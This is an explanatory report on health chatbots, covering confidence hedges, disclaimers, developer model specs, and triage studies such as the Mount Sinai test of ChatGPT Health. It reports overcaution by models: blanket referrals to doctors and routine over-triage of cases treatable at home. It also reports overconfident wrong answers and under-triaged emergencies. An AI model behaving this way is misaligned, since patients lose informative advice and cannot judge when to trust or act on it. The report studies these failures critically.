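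In medicine, models' confidence ratings have been a much poorer guide to whether their answers are right. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, a study from November 2025, GPT-4o gave high confidence scores to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Low confidence was more common on wrong answers (5.6%) than on right ones (0.6%), which technically meets the condition for a useful hedge, but it flagged only four of the 71 mistakes. If people reacted as in the worked example, hedging on the low-confidence answers would widen the gap between how often they follow right and wrong answers by about 2.5 points. Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3 also gave high confidence scores to about 94% of their wrong answers.

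*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no correlation (at most 0.12) between models' stated certainty and their accuracy when they explained radiology to patients. The models presented 88% of their worst errors with high confidence. The figure was 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 94% for GPT-4o mini and 100% for Grok. This spread suggests that overconfidence on medical errors isn't inevitable in LLMs, although 62% is still bad.

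None of those models is current, and the studies of newer ones deal less directly with medical errors. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They instructed the models to hedge when uncertain. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they asked the same question repeatedly and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. They averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model had used a given phrase.

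Different phrases went with very similar levels of confidence. The typical spread in confidence between phrases was 16% of their average for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The meaning of a phrase also shifted with the task. Someone who learned what GPT-5's phrases meant on one set of questions and applied this to another would misjudge its confidence by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 11 on questions of the same kind. A person who gets used to how a chatbot uses "probably" while planning meals may misread the word when asking about chest pain.

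Most of the models ranked their phrases in a similar order from task to task. But when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge, that order became much less stable for most models. A reader may learn more from whether such a model hedges at all than from which hedging words it uses.

Part of the trouble is turning numbers into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions about events such as cancer or a severe drug reaction, and asked them to describe each one using fixed lists of phrases, such as "very unlikely" or "highly uncertain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same prediction, but their choices didn't reliably follow the order of the underlying numbers. They were worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was than how likely the event was. Giving the models the exact summary figures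 didn't solve the problem. Most of the models were small, though GPT-5.4 was among them.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not solve this problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models rated their own right and wrong answers about equally highly on general questions. They also rated an answer with more confidence when it appeared as their own than as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they appeared as the user's and as high as 60% when they appeared as the model's.

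The most useful figure for a patient would be how often a current chatbot's ordinary hedges accompany wrong medical answers and how often they accompany right ones. None of these studies measured this for the newest models they tested. The best guess from the older medical results and the newer general ones is that hedges track accuracy only weakly, but developers replace these systems every few months, and a model can get better at medicine without getting better at hedging.

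## Standing warnings that AI can make mistakes

Chatbots often display a standing disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes," that is the same for every reply, whether or not the chatbot hedges in the reply itself. ChatGPT and Gemini both show one. Developers can add it easily because they don't have to estimate which answers are wrong.

A standing warning appears with good and bad answers alike, so it can't help readers tell them apart. Like a hedge on every answer, it can only make readers more or less wary of everything the AI says.

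A disclaimer could correct a false belief about a chatbot, such as that it can't be wrong because it looks up every answer in a medical database. But "AI can make mistakes" is equally true of a chatbot that is wrong half the time and one that is wrong once in ten thousand answers, and doctors make mistakes too. So people can't tell from the warning how much to trust a chatbot's advice.

A disclaimer could also prompt people to check the chatbot's answers. In the earlier example, a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and readers follow 90% of them, which leads to 74 correct decisions. Suppose a disclaimer makes them check 30 of the 100 answers, chosen regardless of quality, with a pharmacist who steers them to the right decision 90% of the time. They would then make about 79 correct decisions, because they would follow about 13 wrong answers instead of 18 and just as many right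 ones. If the chatbot were right 98% of the time, the same checks would add only about half a correct decision per 100 answers.

The evidence on whether disclaimers change behaviour is mixed. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) cites work suggesting that disclaimers alone may barely affect what people think or do. It also cites a 2021 experiment with conversational assistants in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional.

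### A fuller warning

In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues published *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, an experiment on whether more detailed warnings work better than the generic disclaimer. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the generic disclaimer at the bottom of a simulated chat window.

The other four groups first read a series of cards, each of which described one risk, gave an example from a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the AI's reply. In one example, a user writes that "my partner and I" are thinking about starting a family, and the AI assumes that the partner is a husband. Two groups saw risks from a general list and two saw risks from a list about public health. Within each pair, one group also read cards on how the errors arise, which explained, for example, that LLMs generate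 text from probabilities and that their statements can be hard to trace to a source.

All five groups then saw the same five conversations, with unedited answers from GPT-5.2, and rated their trust in LLMs for health information. They also rated their confidence in deciding when to use an LLM.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Generic disclaimer | Fuller warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in LLMs for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
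| Confidence in deciding when to use them | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The fuller warnings lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific warnings lowered it by 0.26 more than general ones. This may be because people take a risk more seriously when it concerns their own situation, but the two lists also covered different risks, and the public health list may have been more alarming. Explaining how errors arise seemed to lower trust a little further (by 0.21), though this could be chance.

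Zhou and colleagues expected the warnings to make people more confident in deciding when to rely on an LLM. Instead, confidence fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance.

They suggest that the warnings lacked an obvious next step. A warning about smoking implies that people should quit, whereas someone who learns that chatbots make mistakes still has to decide what to do about each question. They cite an analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages work better when they also explain how to respond to the danger. Consistent with this, many participants wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

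### Who changed their minds, and about what

The warnings' effects depended on how much people knew about AI, which Zhou and colleagues measured with two test questions. Among those who saw only the generic disclaimer, the people who knew the least about AI trusted LLMs the most and were the most confident that they could decide when to use one. The fuller warnings narrowed these gaps in trust and confidence.

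The following figures are rough calculations from the published coefficients. Among people who got neither question right, the warnings lowered trust by about 0.7 points and confidence by about 0.6. Among those who got both right, trust fell by only about 0.1 points and confidence rose by about 0.3. The warnings also tended to lower confidence among people who enjoy analytical thinking less.

These patterns are less certain than the overall drop in trust. The researchers ran at least ten such comparisons, and three were statistically significant. Only the link between AI knowledge and confidence remains significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. One of the two questions testing AI knowledge asked how people should approach information from an LLM. The right answer was presumably to treat it with some care, so the link between knowledge and lower trust may partly result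 from the test itself.

The researchers also asked people how comfortable they would be using an LLM, and using a traditional search, for five kinds of task. The table shows how the fuller warnings changed people's preference for an LLM.

| Task | Change in preference for an LLM over search, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with an impairment or condition | −0.30 | Yes |
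| Medical questions | −0.29 | Yes |
| Therapeutic support for mental health | −0.25 | Borderline |
| Healthy lifestyle guidance | −0.11 | No |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | No |

Companionship was the only task for which people preferred LLMs to a list of search results regardless of which warning they had seen. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value a companion for being available and not judging them, and the warnings didn't contradict either quality. But search results offer little companionship, so someone choosing between a chatbot and a friend might respond differently to the same warning. The ranges of uncertainty for companionship and medical questions also overlap, so the study doesn't establish that the warnings had less effect on companionship than on medical questions.

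### Lower trust isn't better judgment

Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes without asking participants to accept or reject any advice, and no professional had checked the five sample answers. The warnings may therefore only have made trusting readers wary, and the study can't show whether participants who knew little about AI had trusted it too much.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of the generic disclaimer, because every group was given one. The disclaimer may have lowered trust slightly or gone unnoticed. The fuller warnings required far more effort than reading a line of small print, because people had to rate the importance of each card and write down their thoughts before they answered questions about trust. Some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

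The cards did help some people notice problems they had missed. One participant wrote, "Some of the responses I thought were fine before it was pointed out". If people could then spot such problems in new answers, this kind of warning would improve their judgment in a way a generic one can't. To test this, researchers would have to show people a mix of right and wrong answers after the cards and see which ones they followed. Other participants drew false lessons. One read an example about privacy and concluded that an AI had obtained a real person's medical records.

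### Models have mostly stopped adding medical disclaimers

Besides showing small print on the screen, an AI tool can include a disclaimer in its answer, such as "I am not a doctor". In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often this happens. In early 2025, they put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times.

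| Year of the models' release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included a disclaimer. The averages make the decline in disclaimers look steadier than it was, because most of the 2024 figure comes from a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added one to 57.2% of its answers. The starting figure also depends on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Its answers rarely included a warning on some of the questions where a mistake could do the most harm.

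Sharma and colleagues also tested models on medical images and report that the share of responses with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure is inconsistent with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of mammograms and skin images, so the average for the four 2025 models would be about 10% even if the other three never added one. The decimal point in 1.05% may be misplaced.

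Models that were more accurate on the images tended to add fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues see this as a safety concern, since even an accurate model can mislead people who take it for a doctor. It could also be reasonable, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes to warn about. The correlation compares models with each other, so it doesn't show whether any model added disclaimers to the answers it got wrong.

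In July 2025, the audit by Reis tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 on 227 questions from real patients about undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to see a medical professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse. Fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor such advice. These results seem at first to contradict the findings above.

Most of the disagreement comes from what each audit counted. Sharma and colleagues looked for statements about the model's own limits and excluded advice to see a doctor. Reis put disclaimers and referrals on one scale and recorded only the strongest one in each answer, so "you should see your GP" counted whether or not "I am not a doctor" came with it. Grok 3, which appears in both audits, never added a disclaimer in Sharma's but gave a firm or urgent referral in 89% of its answers in Reis's. These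 results are compatible because a model can tell people to see a doctor without saying that it isn't a doctor itself.

Both audits tested the models through the developer interface, so their counts exclude warnings that an app shows on screen. Newer models have since surpassed all of those tested and may behave differently.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec on how its models should behave. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the headings of the February 2025 version, which include "Provide information without giving regulated advice" and "Support users in mental health discussions". Under the first, a model could tell someone who felt dizzy about possible causes such as dehydration, but should leave the diagnosis to a professional. Developers could change this default, for example when building a medical product,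 but ordinary users could not.

The line between information and advice is hard to draw. Telling the man with the sore calf that a blood clot can cause this kind of pain is information, but he needs the advice to have it examined today. Confusion about the line spread in late 2025, when rumours on LinkedIn claimed that OpenAI had banned ChatGPT from giving medical advice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that OpenAI denied this. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on medical AI, said that ChatGPT had never been meant to replace expert advice but could still help people understand complex medical topics.

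OpenAI's motives for caution were also mixed. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) listed among its goals both preventing serious harm and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". A disclaimer can protect the company without preventing serious harm, as some participants who read Kim's hedged answers suspected.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for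 themselves. Care includes following relevant professional norms.

On a health question, following professional norms may mean sending someone to a doctor, while respecting human agency means giving them enough information to decide whether to go. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage that describes a model which decides for itself what someone "really" wants as "risking paternalism or worse". The model should raise overlooked consequences and then leave the decision to the person. Mowshowitz nevertheless found the new version of the spec similar to the old one in practice.

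OpenAI wants ChatGPT's health answers to do three things that a fixed disclaimer does not. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, the company wants ChatGPT to notice when it lacks facts about the person's situation, be open about doubt without sounding surer than it should, and make clear when someone needs a doctor.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining the reasons for good behaviour than on rules. When aims conflict, it generally puts safety first, by which it means not undermining human oversight of AI. A question about a rash hardly ever involves that. On ordinary requests, it treats excessive caution as a real drawback and needless caveats as a fault, and it favours frank advice that fits the person's situation.

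Neither document shows how the models behave. *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* cites an analysis in the legal and policy publication Lawfare that argued the constitution's significance would depend partly on how far it "alters how a model behaves". Sharma's audit came before both the constitution and OpenAI's 2026 revision, so neither document can explain why disclaimers had become rare by early 2025.

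### Caution or frank advice

The best argument for caution is that a chatbot often lacks facts a doctor would have. It can't feel a swollen leg, and the Oxford experiment showed that people easily leave out important details. Readers usually can't spot the resulting mistakes, and those who know least about AI may be the least likely to look for them. Sharma and colleagues therefore want every medical answer to include a disclaimer suited to the seriousness of the case.

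However, blanket warnings put people off good advice as well as bad, and they put people off more good advice as models improve. They are also least useful to people with the fewest alternatives, such as those in KFF's March poll who turned to AI because they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, since these people already know that a doctor would be better.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the most useful caution is specific. When GPT-4o missed the brain haemorrhage in the Oxford experiment, its reply included general advice to see a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse, but by then it could have been too late. Sharma's proposal to adapt disclaimers to the case is more promising, although such a warning is no longer really a standing one. "AI can make mistakes" is true, but it gives the man with the sore calf nothing to act on.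 A frank answer would tell him that a chat can't rule out a clot, that someone should examine the leg today, and that he should call an ambulance if he becomes short of breath.

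## Telling people to see a doctor or go to hospital

The frank answer to the man with the sore calf is a referral, because it directs him to a particular kind of human help within a stated time. If every answer includes a referral, people can't use it to judge whether they need care, though a cautious developer may still want one every time because a referral can save a life. Hedging every answer is uninformative for the same reason.

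### What a referral tells the person who gets it

In an invented example, 1,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and 50 of them need urgent care. If the chatbot sends all 1,000 to hospital, it is right about 5% of them, which is the same as each person's chance of needing urgent care before they asked. A more selective chatbot might send 90% of the urgent cases to hospital and 10% of everyone else.

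| | Sends everyone | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| People sent | 1,000 | 140 |
| Urgent cases sent, out of 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Share of those sent who need urgent care | 5% | 32% |
| Share of those not sent who need urgent care | n/a | 0.6% |

A referral from the selective chatbot raises a person's chance of needing urgent care from one in 20 to about one in three, so about two-thirds of the people it refers still don't need to go. Not getting a referral is fairly reassuring. By Bayes' rule, a referral multiplies the odds of needing urgent care by 90% / 10%, or 9, because the chatbot refers 90% of the people who need it and 10% of those who don't. If the chatbot referred everyone, the multiplier would be 100% / 100%, or 1, and a referral wouldn't change the odds.

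If everyone follows the advice, the selective chatbot misses five of the 50 urgent cases and the chatbot that sends everyone to care misses none. If 80% of people follow the selective chatbot's referrals, 36 urgent cases reach care, along with 76 people who don't need it. For the other chatbot to get 36 urgent cases to care, 72% of people would have to follow its advice, and 684 of them would go unnecessarily. People who get the same advice whatever they type have little reason to follow it that often.

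Blanket deferral is advice such as "consult a healthcare professional if you are concerned", which fits any symptom. A confident referral, such as the frank answer about the sore calf, specifies who should see the person, how soon, why, and what would change the advice.

Chatbots have tended to tell people to seek care almost regardless of what is wrong. In the audit by Reis, 97% of answers advised seeing a professional at some point. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested ten ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.2, on 45 cases described by real patients. Two were emergencies, 30 needed a doctor less urgently, and 13 could be treated at home. When simply asked to classify each case, the models were right 63.3% of the time overall, but only 13.4% of the time on cases that could be treated at home. Answering "see a doctor, but it's not an emergency"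 every time would have scored 66.7%.

The models therefore recommended professional help in about 87% of the cases that didn't need it. Even if they also recommended it in every case that did, their advice to seek help would multiply the odds that a case needed it by no more than 1.15. Kopka and Feufel got better results by instructing the models to reason as experienced people do in familiar situations, by recognising the kind of case and then imagining how a course of action would turn out. Accuracy on the self-care cases rose to 29.8%, with no loss on the others. This suggests that the excess referrals are partly due to the instructions the models are given, but the test included only two emergencies, far too few to show that the change was safe.

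### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York was testing whether it sent people to the right level of care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Nature Medicine* that February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

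The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added results such as blood tests and vital signs. They then varied the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. That made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, or 960 prompts. For each prompt, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four lettered options, ranging from staying at home to going to the emergency room now.

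Three physicians had used published guidelines to decide the right level for each scenario. For half of the scenarios, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, where each scenario had one right answer.

| Right level of care | Scenarios | ChatGPT Health agreed | Too little urgency | Too much urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
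| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 2 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

ChatGPT Health recommended too much urgency in 64.8% of responses to the mildest cases and too little in 51.6% of responses to emergencies. The emergency figure, which most newspaper readers will have seen, comes from two scenarios.

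One patient was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 responses, often on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The other was a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 5 of 32 responses, all of them in the version with test results. Several of those responses described some of the results as reassuring, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that normal values may have led the model to underestimate the danger.

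A reviewer questioned how much two conditions could show, so the team added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 responses. With these included, the under-triage rate is 33 out of 192, or 17%. This rate depends on how many asthma and stroke cases the researchers chose to write, so it isn't the rate for emergencies in general either. The same reviewer pointed out that most of the 16 variations hardly affected the answers, so the 960 responses contain much less information than 960 different cases would.

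Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) nevertheless reports that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians thought required emergency care. The narrower finding is still worrying because few people with a drooping face and slurred speech need a chatbot to tell them to get help, but someone whose asthma has slowly worsened since the morning might well ask one.

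When the patient gave only symptoms and history, as most people at home would, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 95% of responses to cases that could be managed at home and 91% of responses to cases that needed a doctor within weeks. The advice to see a doctor therefore didn't distinguish the two groups, though the urgency attached to it may have. Adding test results cut the 95% to 34%. Some of this over-triage is easy to defend. The scenario of a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding accounts for 31 of the 83 over-triaged responses, and many doctors would want to see that patient at some point.

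In one borderline scenario, which closely resembles the case of the man with the sore calf, the patient has swelling in one calf after a long journey. The physicians accepted either going to the emergency room or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report results for this scenario separately, but across the 12 scenarios with these two acceptable answers, only two of 384 responses gave any other advice. So at least 30 of the 32 responses about the calf were acceptable.

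### When the family says it's nothing

Remarks from friends or family who played down the symptoms changed the advice only in the borderline cases. There, 13.3% of recommendations differed from the one for the plain version of the same case, compared with 3.3% when there was no such remark. Ramaswamy and colleagues stress that most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but the count was 21 out of 40, and only three of the 480 borderline responses fell below the least urgent level that the physicians accepted. In the more urgent cases with one right answer, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), which could be chance.

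So the model was swayed mainly where either answer was defensible. That is less alarming than the paper's abstract makes it sound, though in real use a relative's dismissive views may come up many times in one conversation. The test found no clear effect of race, gender or obstacles to care, but the uncertainty ranges are too wide to rule out a meaningful one.

Each response also included a stated confidence, which averaged 79% when the recommendation was right and 76% when it was wrong. Within any one scenario, confidence did not predict accuracy, so a patient could not have used it to decide whether to follow the recommendation.

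### The crisis message

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner, separate from its answer, with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one of the original scenarios, a patient described suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the prompt also contained normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk.

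The team then tested five more scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. Across all seven scenarios, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, and it never appeared in 10 of the 14 versions of those scenarios. The senior author, Girish Nadkarni, told Mount Sinai that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", appearing more reliably for lower-risk patients than for those who had said how they might hurt themselves.

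The evidence for inconsistency is much stronger than the evidence for inversion. The supplementary tables list three scenarios in which an actively suicidal patient had thought of a method and three in which the patient had not. Only one scenario in each group ever triggered the banner. The one in the first group did so in 16 of 32 responses, and the one in the second did so in 23 of 32. The claim of inversion depends entirely on the difference between those two scenarios. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote in their reply to the reviewers that they found no systematic relationship with severity.

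An answer without the banner may still address the danger. In the two psychiatric scenarios with one right answer, which was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in one of 64 responses. But a safety message that can disappear when laboratory results are included is unreliable even if the accompanying text is sound, and a person in crisis may not read a long answer to the end.

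### Letting the model answer in its own words

An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the test did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT (Riddle (2026), *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*), and Pulse Today reports that the company also said it continuously updates the model. The prompts were unlike a normal chat. Each was a single tidy message, and the model had to use only that message and answer with a letter even if it "would normally ask clarifying questions". Ramaswamy and colleagues told their reviewers that tidy, complete information is the best case, so real users would probably fare no better.

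Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* with six later models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, two Claude 4.6 models and two Gemini 3 models. They took the plain version of each of the 60 cases and varied the wording of the message and whether the model had to answer with a letter. When a model answered in prose, two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each decided which letter its main recommendation matched.

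| Message and answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

On the same plain versions, ChatGPT Health had given acceptable answers to 80.0% of the cases and under-triaged one of the four emergencies. The later models were therefore about as good overall, and their rate of under-triaging emergencies ranged from 17% to 50% depending on how the researchers asked and scored the questions. The answer format doesn't always have the same effect. In an earlier experiment by the same group, three models nearly always under-triaged an asthma case when they had to answer with a letter, but never when they answered in prose.

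The models' prose answers explain much of the under-triage. When the models were given the patient's wording, the scorers matched every under-triaged emergency to "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but the answers were more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Across all the cases, 60% of the prose answers made the level of care depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question.

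These answers are close to confident referrals. They say how soon to go, give a reason, and name what would change the advice. A letter can't record those details. A patient who followed the whole plan would probably end up in the right place, so 50% overstates the danger for careful readers, though it may not for everyone. Users in the Oxford experiment often missed the important part of an answer, and a frightened person with no ketone strips has to read as far as the clause about being unable to check their ketones.

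Doctors also disagree about the asthma case. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought that seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours was appropriate. One reviewer's opinion doesn't outweigh the judgement of three physicians working from guidelines. But asthma accounts for 28 of the original 33 failures, so the most-quoted number from the Mount Sinai test depends heavily on a judgement that reasonable doctors might make differently.

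Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the models through the developer interface, not ChatGPT Health itself. The models also generated new answers for each format, so some of the differences may reflect real changes in what the models advised. The researchers ended every conversation after the model's first reply. A test that scripted the patient's answers to the model's questions would be far more informative than any of these formats, and they call it the most important missing experiment. Developers have since released newer models.

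### Whether people go where they are sent

People often don't follow referrals even when a human gives them. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* matched calls to NHS 111, England's non-emergency telephone line, with records of what the callers did next. Of the callers told to go to an emergency department, 42% went and 34% had no recorded contact with any service. Of those advised to look after themselves, 83% used no service. The advice was missing from two-thirds of the records. An Australian study, *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*, found a narrower gap between the two groups.

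Adherence to advice from websites and apps is less certain. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* reports a range of 57% to 67.5%. The 57% seems to be a Dutch result also reported in *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, where 20 of the 35 people who answered a follow-up survey had followed the advice. Both reviews report that people told by a digital tool to go to hospital or call an ambulance tended to choose something less urgent. According to the scoping review, they often thought the advice unnecessary because the algorithms were so risk-averse. One would expect this if people learn that a tool sends almost everybody for care.

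The largest recent figures come from Symptomate, a free website run by the company Infermedica. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared the site's older questionnaire with a newer chatbot. The chatbot used an LLM for conversation, but the same medical reasoning engine chose the recommendation in both. Users could then say what they intended to do.

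| Service | What was measured | Followed advice to go to an emergency department | Followed advice to look after themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS 111, by telephone | Records | 42% | 83% |
| Australian line, by telephone | Records | 69% | 78% |
| Symptomate questionnaire | Intentions | 11% | 62% |
| Symptomate chatbot | Intentions | 24% | 85% |

In every row, people followed advice to stay at home more often than advice to go to hospital. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, because following self-care advice takes no effort and most minor illnesses get better. Going to hospital takes an evening and, in some countries, costs a lot of money.

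The conversation may not be why the chatbot did better than the questionnaire at both ends, even though the two shared a reasoning engine. Users chose which version to use, and only 54% of those who started the chatbot finished, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. Then 31% of the chatbot's users answered the question about their intentions, compared with 6% of the questionnaire's. People who finish an eight-minute chat and then answer a survey may be more inclined to follow the chatbot's advice. The researchers also worked for Infermedica. Even if the figures are accurate, three-quarters of the chatbot's users who were told to go to an emergency room did not intend to go.

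### What Ada's users planned and what they did

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026, NEJM AI) followed 1,470 adults for long enough to see whether they did what they intended. They used Ada, the symptom-assessment tool that outperformed ChatGPT in the German trial, through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. The company behind Ada helped shape what the study tested, because it and CUF jointly designed the services that the app offered after each assessment. The company also hosts the paper on its website. Germany's research ministry funded the work.

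Participants said what they planned to do, answered Ada's questions, read its report, and stated their plan again. The app showed links for booking care, such as a video consultation, only after that. The researchers learned what 721 people had done by checking health records for the next 14 days and surveying people with no recorded visit.

| | Plan before the report | Plan after the report | Plan before, people with known behaviour | What they did |
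|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 17.8% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 53.0% | 57.3% | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency care | 9.4% | 10.8% | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 12.6% | 5.0% | 13.0% | n/a |

Ada's report recommended primary care to 75% of participants, but only about 20% planned to seek it after reading the report. A third of participants changed their plans, but the changes largely cancelled out. The main effect was that fewer people were unsure, and the big shift to primary care came later.

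The quality judgements show the same pattern. A panel of senior CUF physicians decided what level of care each patient had needed, judging emergency department visits separately. The share of plans that were appropriate rose from 30.0% before the report to 35.3% after it, and the share that were inappropriate stayed at just over 59%. But 64.4% of the care people actually received was appropriate.

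Cotte and colleagues attribute the result to the whole package because they couldn't see who had clicked on which link. The booking links may explain most of the effect. Somebody who plans to see a specialist may take a same-day appointment with a general practitioner if they can book it with one tap. But the study had no control group, so people could have changed their minds because of the illness itself, and some would have ended up in primary care anyway. The panel also judged care from the notes of the visit, so it couldn't assess people who stayed at home. Those notes presumably showed what kind of doctor had seen the patient, which may have made the care received look more suitable.

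Of the 717 people with both a plan and an outcome, 96 had planned to seek emergency care and 152 did, which contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that the tool reduced emergency visits. The increase wasn't necessarily bad. The panel rated 72% of emergency visits as appropriate, and people who hadn't planned to go made over half of those appropriate visits.

Ada's emergency referrals seemed somewhat informative. When it had recommended emergency care, 32 of 39 emergency visits were appropriate (82%), compared with 63 of the other 93 (68%), though the difference could be due to chance. Physicians could assess 29 people who had planned an emergency visit but went elsewhere, and thought 27 had been right not to go. Ada had told the other two to seek emergency care; one had pneumonia and the other a suspected broken wrist.

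In an earlier pilot, *Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, 86% of patients in a British surgery's waiting room said using Ada wouldn't have changed their decision. They had already made the trip by the time they used the tool, so it was unlikely to change their minds.

### What confident wording might do

There is little direct evidence on confident referral. None of these studies randomly assigned people with the same symptoms to a vague or a specific referral and then recorded who sought care. Symptomate's two versions differed in far more than wording, and Ada's users all saw the same kind of report.

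The experiments on explanations and hedges suggest what such a trial would find. Confident, well-explained advice would probably persuade more people to go, including people who didn't need to. In the example of 1,000 people, suppose clearer wording raises the share who obey from 50% to 80%:

| | Extra urgent cases who reach care | Extra people who go unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Selective chatbot | 13.5 | 28.5 |
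| Chatbot that sends everyone | 15 | 285 |

Confident wording helps a similar number of urgent cases whether or not the chatbot is selective about referrals, but it leads to ten times as many unnecessary trips when the chatbot is indiscriminate. Referrals therefore need to be selective before it is worth wording them more confidently.

Giving a reason for the advice could help people catch mistakes as well as persuade them. Someone told to go to hospital "because you said the pain began suddenly" can reply that it didn't. The Llama 3 user in the Oxford experiment similarly noticed that the model had misread the symptoms. Saying what would change the advice should also help, since people can watch for a warning sign even if they can't judge a diagnosis. Both ideas are plausible but untested, and a trial would have to include some wrong referrals.

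### A chatbot that follows a flowchart
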